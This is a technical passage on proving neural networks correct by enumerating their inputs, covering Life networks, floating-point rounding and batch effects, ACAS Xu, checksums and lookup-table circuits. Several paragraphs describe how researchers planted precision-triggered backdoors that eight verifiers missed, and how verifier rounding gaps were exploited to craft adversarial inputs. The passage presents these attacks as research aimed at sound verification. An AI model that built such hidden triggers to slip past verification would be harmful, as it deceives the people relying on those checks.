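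The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bökman and Kahl describe a network whose first layer uses only one of two inputs and whose second layer multiplies everything by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, even though the first layer is not symmetric. A network that fails the comparison may therefore still be symmetric, but without proof of that, the tester has to run the full list.

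A developer can also impose the symmetry on a Life network with one three-by-three layer by replacing each filter with the average of its eight rotated and reflected versions. Each filter then has one weight for the centre, one for the corners and one for the sides. The new network needs only 102 checks, apart from possible rounding effects. At 2.24 million runs a second, this saves about a fifth of a millisecond, so for single neighbourhoods it is simpler to check all 512.

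Weight sharing does make a network symmetric under shifts on a wrapped board. If the network also has a small receptive field, it doesn't need whole-board enumeration. So the large reductions in the table are useful mainly for networks that share weights but whose outputs still depend on distant cells, for example through averaging over the whole board. The transformer of May 2025 is not one of these networks, because it uses position codes.

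### Parallel runs and early stopping

The runs are independent, so any number of machines can share them, though the total computation stays the same. Each machine takes a range of numbers, converts them to boards, and reports any failures and the smallest margin it finds. If the network has all 512 symmetries, a thousand machines at a billion boards a second each could finish the 8-by-8 check in ten hours. A missing range leaves a gap in the proof, so the program that collects the results has to confirm that the ranges cover the whole domain.

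A single processor can also work on many inputs at once. This especially suits Google's Life circuit, which has 336 active logic gates. A 64-bit processor applies AND or OR to 64 pairs of bits in one instruction, so it can run one such gate on all 512 neighbourhoods in eight instructions. The entire check takes a few thousand instructions.

A program that only needs to determine whether the network is correct can stop at the first failure. If *F* of the *T* inputs give a wrong answer and the program visits the inputs in random order without repeats, it finds the first failure after (*T* + 1)/(*F* + 1) runs on average. For the network with the mistyped weight, which fails on 28 of the 512 neighbourhoods, this is 513/29, or about 18 runs. If a network for 8-by-8 boards is wrong on 1% of them, the program finds a failure after about 100 runs. The search takes the full 585 years only if the network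 is correct or very nearly correct.

Counting upwards from 0 can find errors much more slowly. The mistyped network gives its first wrong answer at number 257, more than halfway through the list. To avoid this, a program can multiply each number by a fixed odd number and keep only the last *D* binary digits. This changes the order but still visits every input exactly once.

A regular order is better if the run may never finish. A program that counts upwards has checked every board whose top-left cell is dead by the halfway point, which is a complete proof for those boards. Beer ordered his search by the number of live cells, so his unfinished search of 8-by-8 patterns is still complete for those with at most 11 live cells.

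## Computer arithmetic and repeatability

When a thousand machines share a check, each of them has to give the same output for the same input, and so does the machine that later uses the network. Several things can prevent this:

- A layer that uses random numbers may still be on. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen internal numbers to zero during training, and someone has to switch it off afterwards.
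- The computer may add the same numbers in a different order.
- The program may process the input in a batch of a different size.
- Another processor or software version may carry out the same calculation differently.
- A faster, less precise number format may take the place of float32.

Switching off the random layers takes one line of code. The other four causes are harder to remove because they all involve rounding.

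### A sum that depends on its order

Float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits of every result and rounds off the rest. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not the next one, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 when the computer works from left to right. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, the result is 1.

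Ordinary-sized numbers can cause the same problem. Suppose a unit in a Life network should detect at least three live neighbours. It adds 0.1 for each live neighbour, subtracts 0.3, and is on if the result is 0 or more. Neither 0.1 nor 0.3 has a finite binary expansion, so float32 stores the nearest values it can represent, which are 13,421,773 × 2⁻²⁷ and 40,265,320 × 2⁻²⁷. The table shows each step of the sum for three live neighbours, in multiples of 2⁻²⁷.

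| Terms added | 0.3 subtracted last | 0.3 subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,421,773 | −40,265,320 |
| 2 | 26,843,546 | −26,843,548 (rounded from −26,843,547) |
| 3 | 40,265,320 (rounded from 40,265,319) | −13,421,775 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |

The unit is on in the first order and off in the second. The exact sum of the stored numbers is −1, so both results are slightly wrong. A check that used the first order would find no fault, but a program that used the second would misjudge all 112 neighbourhoods with exactly three live neighbours. Subtracting 0.25 instead of 0.3 would make the order irrelevant, because it leaves a margin of about 0.05 on either side.

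### Batches and processors

The order of additions can change even if nobody edits the program. A graphics processor (GPU) divides its work among many cores, and some operations add the cores' results in whatever order they finish. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used neural-network library, describes an optional feature that can also change the order. It times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest, which may differ the next time the program starts. PyTorch has settings that turn this feature off and replace unrepeatable operations, or stop with an error where no replacement exists.

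Getting the same result from several runs of a program does not prove that it is repeatable, because later runs may differ. *Mind the Gap: Revealing Inconsistencies Across Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2025) reports an operation that was deterministic on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

A program that gives identical results on every run can still give a different result for an input when it processes other inputs at the same time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and produces identical bits each time. But when it multiplies a single row on its own, and then as the first of 2,048 rows, the results differ by up to 1,669.25, though they would be equal in exact arithmetic. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values total about two billion,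 so the difference is less than one part in a million of that total.

Results can depend on batch size because the GPU program's method depends on the size of the job. With many rows, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With only a few rows, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. When a language model is used online, the load on the server determines the batch size, so the same question can get different answers even at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter a model's responses.

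Repeatable results at one input length or batch size are weak evidence of repeatability at another. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a small language model gave identical numbers at all three batch sizes tested when its input was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batching changed the numbers behind its choices in about 54% of steps with batches of 8 or 16, and in none with batches of 32.

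PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) does not guarantee that an input will produce bitwise identical results in a batch and alone, or on a CPU and a GPU. This matters for a Life network because a tester will naturally run all 512 neighbourhoods as one batch, while a user runs one board.

The argument that 512 checks are enough to verify the network on every grid assumes that the network applies the same function at every cell. Rounding also weakens this argument. According to Thinking Machines Lab, some CPU programs process part of an array with instructions that handle several numbers at once and the rest with ordinary instructions, and the results are not always identical to the last bit. Two cells with identical neighbourhoods on the same board could therefore get slightly different raw outputs.

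One remedy is to write batch-invariant GPU programs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines these as programs that, on fixed hardware and software, produce the same bits for an input regardless of the batch's size, its other contents and the input's position in it. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's throughput fell by 56% when a single request needed repeatable results, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model that uses batch-invariant programs throughout, including two attention programs designed to add in the same order, and reports negligible overhead for the attention step. Either slowdown is trivial for a network with 512 inputs, but batch invariance does not ensure the same result on different hardware.

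### When every order gives the same sum

For some networks, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a standard fact about rounding to prove a theorem that identifies many of these networks. The theorem applies when weights and inputs are multiples of suitable powers of two. For example, if a layer's inputs are multiples of 1/2 and its weights are multiples of 1/4, every product is a multiple of 1/8. If the offset is also a multiple of 1/8, so is every sum.

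Float32 computes every sum in the network exactly, in any order, if the absolute values of the terms in each sum, including the offset, add up to at most 2²⁴ grid units for every input in the domain.

At every point in the addition, the partial sum is a whole number of grid units, because each term is. Its absolute value is no larger than the sum of the terms' absolute values, which is at most 2²⁴ units. Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, and multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so each partial sum is exact and no rounding occurs. This holds for any order of addition. A ReLU either keeps a number or replaces it with zero, so the next layer also receives exact numbers on a grid, and the same argument applies there.

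The condition limits the sum of the absolute values because large terms can cancel. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but the absolute values total 33,554,433, about twice the limit. The theorem also requires standard float32 or wider arithmetic that rounds to the nearest value, and numbers that stay within the format's range.

The hand-built Life network meets the condition easily. All its weights are whole numbers, so the grid unit is 1. The first layer computes 2*N* + *c* minus 4, 5, 7 or 8, and its largest total is 16 + 1 + 8 = 25, for the full neighbourhood. The second layer combines four ReLU outputs, which for that neighbourhood are 13, 12, 10 and 9, for a total of 44. The limit is more than 380,000 times as large. The largest total in the Life networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified is also 44. For these networks, one pass over the 512 neighbourhoods covers every batch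 size and every processor that meets the theorem's conditions.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum found the same effect by experiment. In *Numerical Precision Difference (f32) between CPU (MKL) and GPU (cuDNN)*, a small convolutional network produces bit-identical outputs on a CPU and a GPU when its inputs are numbers such as 1 or 0.5, but not when they are 1/7.

Changing the hardware or software that does the adding can also make the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, which sums in a format wide enough to avoid rounding until the end. Fixing one order makes a program repeatable, but two programs that use different orders can still give different results.

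### Trained weights

A trained weight is also a multiple of a power of two, since float32 can store nothing else, but that power is usually so small that sums exceed the limit of 16.8 million units. For example, the stored value of 0.1 is 13,421,773 units of 2⁻²⁷, so two such terms total 26.8 million units.

For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error instead. Let *u* = 2⁻²⁴, the largest relative error of a single rounding. A float32 sum of *n* terms differs from the exact sum by at most γₙ times the total of the terms' absolute values, in every order, where γₙ = *nu*/(1 − *nu*), or roughly *nu*. Applied to one layer after another, this gives

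ε(new) = |*W*| ε(old) + γₙ (|*W*| (|*h*| + ε(old)) + |*b*|).

*W* stands for the layer's weights, *b* for its offsets and *h* for the exact numbers entering it. The first part of the bound is the previous layer's error, magnified by the weights, and the second is the new rounding error. The bound starts at zero because the network's inputs are exact, and a ReLU never increases an error. If the exact output is farther from the threshold than the final ε, the network makes the same decision in every order.

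Gilpin's hand-built network needs a rounding-error bound, because weights such as 4/3 have no finite binary expansion. Its first layer and one of the two sums in its second layer use only multiples of 1/4, so they are exact. The other sum contains thirds and can pick up rounding error. With eight live neighbours, the absolute values of its four terms total 23, so the bound is about 23 × 4 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.0000055. Storing the fractions in float32 and adding the two sums together contribute less than 0.000002 more. The margin is 0.5, so no order of addition can change any of the 512 answers.

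A tester usually has only the float32 outputs, not the exact ones. A measured margin of more than 2ε is then enough, because the measured output can differ from the exact one by up to ε, and so can an output computed in any other order. If the network uses sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU, the tester must also allow for the library's error in computing that function.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the bound for a network that converts Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999 into numbers. Its early layers are exact, but the last one has weights such as 0.01, which cannot be stored exactly. Together, the inexact weights and the rounding during computation cause an error of at most 0.0088 on any numeral. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number gives the right answer as long as the error is below 0.5, about 57 times that maximum.

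Some networks have a smaller margin for rounding error. The same team tested five networks for invented tax schedules, with incomes up to $2 million and a permitted error of $1. In one fixed float32 run over every whole-dollar income, the largest errors were between $0.07 and $0.11. But the error bounds that hold for every order of addition ranged from $0.94 to $2.63, so only one of the five networks is proved to stay within $1 whatever the order. The other four may well stay within it too, because the bounds assume that rounding errors never cancel.

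### Less precise formats and faster convolutions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list settings in which neither result applies. Several of them replace float32 with formats that keep fewer digits:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Holds every whole number up to |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 |
| TF32 (inputs to a multiplication) | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

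The certified shortest-path network fails at the first step in float16. It must subtract an edge length of 5 from its starting value of 4,096, but float16 cannot represent 4,091 because it holds only even numbers in that range. On a corridor of 40 cells, the maze network first went wrong when run for 684 steps in float16 and for 88 in bfloat16. A separate run in exact integers showed that these are the first step counts that produce a number the format cannot hold.

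TF32 is the easiest of these formats to use by accident, because on recent NVIDIA GPUs PyTorch uses it by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. A tester might feed the 512 neighbourhoods to a Life network as a matrix, in full float32, while users run the same weights as a convolution over a board, in TF32. Between 4 and 8, TF32 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so the eight neighbour weights from *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* that range from 4.2058 to 4.2075 would round to at most two values. TF32 sums can also differ between processors, because AMD's MI300 rounds them down while NVIDIA's chips round them to the nearest value.

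The hand-built Life network is safe in all four formats. Its largest total, 44, is below even bfloat16's limit of 256, and the proof works the same way with that smaller limit.

The proof also does not cover Winograd or fast Fourier transform (FFT) convolution. Both save multiplications by first transforming the inputs and weights, so they never compute the partial sums in the proof. Even if a network passes the exactness test for ordinary convolution, using it with either method requires a separate argument or a new run of the 512 checks with that method.

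### Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic

Many verification programs analyse a network's formulas as if computers handled real numbers without rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs for which such proofs fail. They used a verifier meant to decide whether any small change to an image can alter a network's answer. They darkened each image until the verifier only just declared it safe, and found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. Then they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the network gave a wrong answer when run on a computer.

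An adversarial attack was tried on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases for the Winograd implementation and in between 8 and 18 for each of the others. The network and the verifier's verdict were the same for each implementation, so the differences in success rate came from the arithmetic.

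The attack depends on finding an input with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard prove that such inputs exist for any continuous network that is robust on some input but does not always give the same answer. As the input changes gradually from a robust one to a non-robust one, the worst-case margin passes through every value in between, however small. This argument does not apply to the 512 neighbourhoods, because no inputs lie between them. A finite domain has a smallest margin, which a tester can measure and compare with the rounding error.

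Jia and Rinard also suggest removing the error by rounding. If all exact sums are multiples of a known step, and the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. In the hand-built Life network the step is 1, so this would work even with Winograd convolution as long as the error stays below one half.

Szász and colleagues show that someone can design a network to behave very differently from its formulas when deployed. They planted units that compute sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and used that result to switch on wrong answers. In PyTorch on a GPU, one network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed the backdoor triggered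 by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by order, although none of the environments tested set off that last one.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, so the risk is mainly with networks from untrusted sources. Even with enumeration, a Life network with such a hidden unit could pass all 512 checks on the tester's machine and fail all of them on the user's. The network would fail the exactness condition, because the absolute values of the unit's terms sum to more than 2²⁴.

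According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier can be sound for a deployed network if the order, precision and rounding of the network's arithmetic operations are fixed and the verifier follows all three. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that common formats for exchanging networks do not specify enough of this detail, and proposes verifying the program's source code instead.

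### Checking the program that will run

Enumeration needs no model of the arithmetic if the tester runs the deployed program itself. Jia and Rinard argue this in their work on aircraft collision avoidance, where they enumerate inputs on the target system or an accurate simulation of it. Each output includes whatever rounding occurred, so the comparison with the specification is exact. But the result applies only to the configuration that produced the outputs.

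A network can easily end up running in a different configuration from the one tested without anyone noticing. Jia and Rinard ran all 860,672 inputs in batches, using PyTorch on a workstation. An aircraft would presumably process one situation at a time on different hardware, so a proof for the aircraft would require repeating the enumeration in that setup.

If a network meets neither the exactness condition nor the error bound, its certificate should list the processor, the software versions, the number format and the batch shape. A user can keep the shape fixed by always running 512 neighbourhoods at once and filling any unused places with empty neighbourhoods. With some GPU methods, an input's position in the batch also affects the order of addition. The tester can account for this by running every neighbourhood in every position. This takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 checks, but only 512 batch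 runs.

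## Shrinking a large input domain until it can be enumerated

When there are too many inputs to run one by one, a tester can sometimes prove that a single run covers many of them. One run covers two inputs if the network must give the same answer for both and the specification requires the same answer for both. Symmetry can meet this condition, but it saves too few runs on large boards. The savings can be much larger for networks that round their inputs, pass through few internal states or consist of small units.

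### Rounding the inputs

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers computed a table of scores for five advisories (a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action) in millions of situations. The table takes up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight control systems, so they trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes.

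Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. In float32, five numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible bit patterns, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Jia and Rinard made this domain finite in practice by adding a layer that rounds each number to the nearest value in the table used for training. There are 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, which gives

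32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 inputs.

Let *q* be the rounding and *f* the original network. For a reading *x*, the aircraft runs *f*(*q*(*x*)). All readings that round to the same grid point give *f* the same input, so one run covers them all. To verify a property such as "in this region, advise a strong left turn", the tester runs *f* on every grid point that some reading in the region rounds to.

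Jia and Rinard trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and a large one with seven layers of 100. A full pass over the 860,672 inputs on one processor core took 0.384 seconds with the small network and 0.866 with the large one. The stored outputs can then be checked against any number of properties. They also checked one property with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations. Running on several cores, ReluVal took 0.622 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one. ReluVal thus took about 275 times longer on the large network, while enumeration took only 2.3 times longer, because enumeration time for a fixed set of inputs depends only on how long each run takes.

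That property concerns a small region. Jia and Rinard count only 60 grid points in it, and checking them took two milliseconds. Their description of this shorter check has two flaws. It gives the required answer as "weak right" on all 60 points, although the property requires "strong left". It also omits some points that their definition includes. The region covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid's directions are about 0.157 apart. A reading of −0.395 lies inside the region but rounds to −0.471, outside it. Including that direction adds at least 30 points. The full run covers these points, so only the shorter check has a gap.

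The proof applies to the network with the rounding layer and does not carry over to the same weights without it. Rounding also makes the advice coarser. The grid's directions are 9 degrees apart, so two intruders whose directions differ by almost 9 degrees can be rounded to the same position. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because rounding to the nearest table entry gave effective advice in earlier simulations.

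The properties are also much weaker than full correctness. The small network recommends the same action as the table on 96.87% of grid points, and the large one on 98.54%. If the table were the specification, the small network would fail on about 27,000 inputs and the large one on about 12,600.

### From single answers to whole flights

Even if every network output has the required property, the aircraft may still collide. Whether they do depends on how the aircraft receiving the advisories responds to each one, where it is a second later, and which advisory the network gives next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore examined whole flights with the original 45 networks. They looked for near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

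They assumed ideal conditions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Their method works backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small boxes by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing.
2. For each box, calculate which states one second earlier could have led there.
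3. Round those earlier states and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the box.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop if none remain, or if one has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter can begin.

If the search from every box runs out of states to explore, no flight of the rounded system ends in a near collision. Starting from the near collisions avoids following the many flights that never come close to one.

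The first attempt used 1,267,200 boxes and found near collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran then restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Proving the rounded system safe in this range took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The rounded system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and finer rounding led to a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. They also prove that repeatedly halving the rounding steps must eventually produce either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real near collision in the original.

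Random simulations were misleading about the risk. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Across 150 million simulations of each kind, no near collision occurred when the aircraft's own speed was above 452 feet per second, but the backward search found near collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second.

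The ideal assumptions strengthen the counterexamples, because the system fails even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. But they weaken the safety proof, because real intruders turn and real sensors have errors. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. For whole flights, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead uses a verifier to show that the network's outputs always satisfy a suitable condition, then proves by induction that the system stays safe for any number of control steps.

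None of these results applies directly to equipment in service. For regulatory reasons, Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they trained networks on tables from an open-source version. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also studies open-source versions and describes them as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early prototypes.

### Merging inputs that lead to the same internal state

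Rounding changes the network, but in some networks many inputs already lead to the same internal state. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grouped such inputs to certify a network for the Luhn checksum on 16-digit card numbers, which took 0.11 seconds. Running all 10¹⁶ inputs at a billion a second would take 116 days.

The checksum doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right. If doubling gives a two-digit number, the checksum adds its digits together, so 0, 1, 2, …, 9 become 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The card number is valid if the sum of all the resulting digits is a multiple of 10.

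A three-digit version is small enough to check by hand. It doubles only the middle digit. For 471, the 7 doubles to 14, whose digits add to 5, so the sum is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and the number is valid.

Suppose the first layer of a network computes this sum, *s*, and passes it to several ReLUs with different offsets. For any whole number *m*, the expression

ReLU(*s* − *m* + 1) − 2 ReLU(*s* − *m*) + ReLU(*s* − *m* − 1)

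is 1 when *s* = *m* and 0 for every other whole number *s*. The second layer adds up this expression for *m* = 0, 10 and 20, so the network outputs 1 for valid numbers and 0 for all others.

There are 1,000 three-digit strings, but the output depends only on the digit sum *s*. The two-digit prefixes 45, 90 and 27 all sum to 9, so adding the same third digit to each must give the same output. A program can therefore read one position at a time and keep only the distinct sums.

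| Digits read | Strings | Possible sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 145 |

For three digits, the program finishes by checking the output for the 28 sums from 0 to 27. For 16 digits, it performs 10,960 additions and ends with the 145 sums from 0 to 144, which are the states in the certificate.

The program must also keep track of the correct answer. If a wrong weight in the first layer counts a middle 7 as 6 instead of 5, the network computes a sum of 10 for both 034 and 074 and accepts both. The correct sum for 074 is 9. A program that stored only the network's state would treat the two strings as one case, check 034 and miss the error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore store each internal state together with the remainder of the correct sum when divided by 10. The two strings have remainders 0 and 9, so the program checks them separately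 and finds the error.

The same method certified networks for ten invented checksums on strings of 8 to 14 digits, but its success depends on the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the small number of states to small, simple weights and few active units. In a trained network, each hidden unit usually has its own weights, so the internal state is a long list of numbers that few inputs share exactly. In the worst case, there are as many states as inputs, and merging saves nothing. Merging nearly equal states requires a further argument. The exactness theorem ensures that rounding does not separate states that should be equal.

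Their routing network allows a simpler kind of merging. Its weights for 12 of the 32 address bits are exactly zero, so changing those bits cannot change the output. One run therefore covers all 2¹² = 4,096 addresses that differ only in those bits. This leaves 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, and checking them took 23 seconds. At the same speed, checking every address would have taken about 26 hours.

The specification must also ignore the 12 bits, and it does, because each route depends on at most the first 20 bits of the address. If one route had depended on the 21st bit, the network would have been wrong on some addresses, and a check of the 2²⁰ patterns with that bit fixed could have missed those errors.

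### Following only the states that can occur

The gene finder from the same project accepts DNA sequences of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and DNA's four letters form 4³ = 64 triplets, called codons. The network outputs the amino acid each codon stands for if the codon is inside a gene, and "not in a gene" otherwise. It keeps track of where it is by carrying a few numbers, called its state, from one codon to the next.

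A program started from the state in which all these numbers are zero and fed the network each of the 64 codons. It recorded every new state and repeated the process from each one until no new states appeared. The search found only three states, which gives 3 × 64 = 192 combinations of state and codon. The program checked the output and the next state for each combination.

The network starts in one of the three states, and from each of them, every codon takes it to one of the three. By induction, it never reaches an unchecked state, regardless of the sequence's length. The certificate took less than a second to compute and covers every sequence whose first codon begins at the first letter.

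For many trained networks, this search would not finish in a reasonable time, because their states contain fractional values that rarely repeat exactly. Rounding the state after each step would help, much as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph networks force every node into one of a fixed set of states. The network that people use must then include this rounding.

Searching only the situations that can occur also helps when most inputs make no sense. The project's tic-tac-toe network receives the contents of nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks. This gives 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns, few enough to enumerate, but many are impossible, such as a board with nine crosses, and no specification could give the right move for them. The claim to prove, that the network never loses, is also about whole games.

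A program can check this by following the network's move in each position and every possible reply until each game ends. In 33 of the 694 positions, several moves tied for the top score. The choice between them depends on how the surrounding program breaks ties, so the team followed every tied move instead of testing only one tie-breaking rule. The network lost none of the resulting 1,264 games. The team had predicted 549 games with no losses and had not foreseen the ties.

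The result holds for any way of breaking ties, but only if the network has made every move for its side since the start of the game. If it takes over from another player, it may face a position that its own play would never have produced. It might still do well from there, but the 1,264 games do not prove it.

### Turning neurons into tables

Another approach is to make every neuron small enough to enumerate on its own, instead of looking for repetition in the whole network as in the methods above. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) did this for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can configure after manufacture. Much of an FPGA consists of small lookup tables, each of which reads six bits and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible inputs.

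A neuron that reads *X* bits has 2^*X* possible inputs. A program can run the neuron on each input and record the output in a table, whatever the neuron calculates internally. In one example from the paper, a neuron that reads six bits uses ten 32-bit numbers, or 320 bits, while its table needs 64 bits.

If every table is complete, the circuit gives exactly the same output as the network on every input. Each first-layer table matches its neuron on every possible combination of bits, so the second-layer tables receive the same bits as the second-layer neurons and produce the same outputs, and so on through the network. The tables have to be complete because nobody knows in advance which combinations will arise deep inside the network. NullaNet, an earlier method, filled its tables from samples, so its circuits only approximated the original network.

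The number of rows to check is the sum of the neurons' table sizes, so a network with 1,000 neurons that each read six bits has 64,000 rows, however many input bits the whole network has. But each extra bit that a neuron reads doubles the size of its table. By Umuroglu and colleagues' formula, a neuron with one output bit needs one six-input lookup table if it reads six bits, 85 if it reads 12, and about 89 million if it reads 32. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) lists this growth as a weakness of LogicNets. Umuroglu and colleagues limited the growth by giving each neuron few connections and each signal few bits, with a maximum of 15 bits per neuron.

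Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Table Net*, applied the idea to convolutional networks. Their filters read at most 16 bits, so each has at most 65,536 rows, which a standard computer can fill in under a millisecond. They give an example with four input bits and 20 weights. The first layer has four filters, each with a window of three bits:

(10, −1, 3), (6, −5, 4), (4, 4, −3) and (4, 4, 3).

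The filters run on the first three bits and then on the last three, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second layer multiplies the four results from the first three bits by −5, 0, 9 and −5, and the four from the last three bits by −5, 4, 0 and 0. If the total is above zero, the output is 1.

For the input 0001, the first window contains only zeros and contributes nothing. The second window contains 001, which gives 3, 4, 0 and 3 after the ReLU. The total is −5 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 1, so the output is 1. For 0101, the first window contributes 16 and the second −25, so the total is −9 and the output is 0. Working through all 16 inputs shows that the 20 weights implement a short rule, which is to output 1 only for 0001.

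The table also includes a case with no margin. For 0000, the total is exactly 0 and the output is 0. A program that treated a total of zero as positive would not match the table on that row.

*PixLUT* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) extends these tables to larger networks, using convolutional networks in which every neuron reads at most six bits. Training first selects each neuron's inputs from as many as 720 candidates, then selects what the neuron computes from them. The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, first rounds each colour value from 256 levels to eight. After this rounding, there are still 2⁹²¹⁶ possible 32-by-32 images, or about 10²⁷⁷⁴.

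The two convolutional layers have 64 and 768 filters, and each filter uses the same table at every position, so 832 × 64 = 53,248 rows describe both layers completely. The rest of the network already consists of six-input tables, followed by a count of the votes for each category. Soegeng and colleagues also simulated the finished circuit on every test image, and its predictions always matched the trained network's.

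*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) trains networks made entirely of six-input tables, so there are no neurons to convert. The table entries are not fixed at 0 or 1 during training. An earlier version of the method lost substantial accuracy in deep networks, which the paper attributes partly to how that version turned the entries into bits.

Small neurons reduce accuracy. The PixLUT network classifies 74.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while circuits that use ordinary arithmetic reach between 80% and 91% in the paper's comparison. PixLUT is much faster and produces an answer in about 59 nanoseconds.

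The tables prove only that the circuit matches the trained network, which classifies 74.9% of the test images correctly, so the circuit makes the same mistakes on the rest. In the four-generation Life network, checking each block was enough to show that the whole network was correct, because each block had its own specification, computing one step of Life. We have no such specification for a single neuron in a photograph classifier, so its table can only be compared with the neuron itself.

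Proving something about the whole circuit takes another method. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks with three layers of two-input gates. They used a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist, to try to prove that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could never change a confident prediction. The solver finished within the eight-hour limit for most of their networks. On a dataset of German credit applicants, however, it did not finish in time for networks with more than 100 gates per layer, even though each gate has a table of only four rows.

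## Proving correctness without running every input

Kresse and colleagues used a SAT solver to draw conclusions about all possible inputs without running their circuits on each one. Similar methods for ordinary networks analyze the weights, so one argument can cover a huge number of inputs. However, some may stop without reaching a conclusion, and others guarantee only that a certain share of the network's answers is right.

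### Searching for a mistake

To verify a network with a solver, a tester writes down conditions that describe a mistake and asks for values that satisfy them all. For the hand-built Life network, let *p*₁ to *p*₉ be the cells, with *p*₅ in the centre. The conditions are:

- each of *p*₁ to *p*₉ is 0 or 1;
- *N* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₆ + *p*₇ + *p*₈ + *p*₉;
- *x* = 2*N* + *p*₅;
- *y* = ReLU(*x* − 4) − ReLU(*x* − 5) − ReLU(*x* − 7) + ReLU(*x* − 8);
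- either *y* > 0.5 and the rule gives a dead cell, or *y* ≤ 0.5 and the rule gives a live one.

The rule gives a live cell when *N* = 3, or when *N* = 2 and *p*₅ = 1. Any values that meet all five conditions describe a neighbourhood that the network gets wrong, and one run of the network confirms the error. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the network is right on all 512 neighbourhoods. With the mistyped top-left weight, *x* would be 2*N* + *p*₅ + *p*₁, and the solver could return the neighbourhood in which only *p*₁ and *p*₂ are alive.

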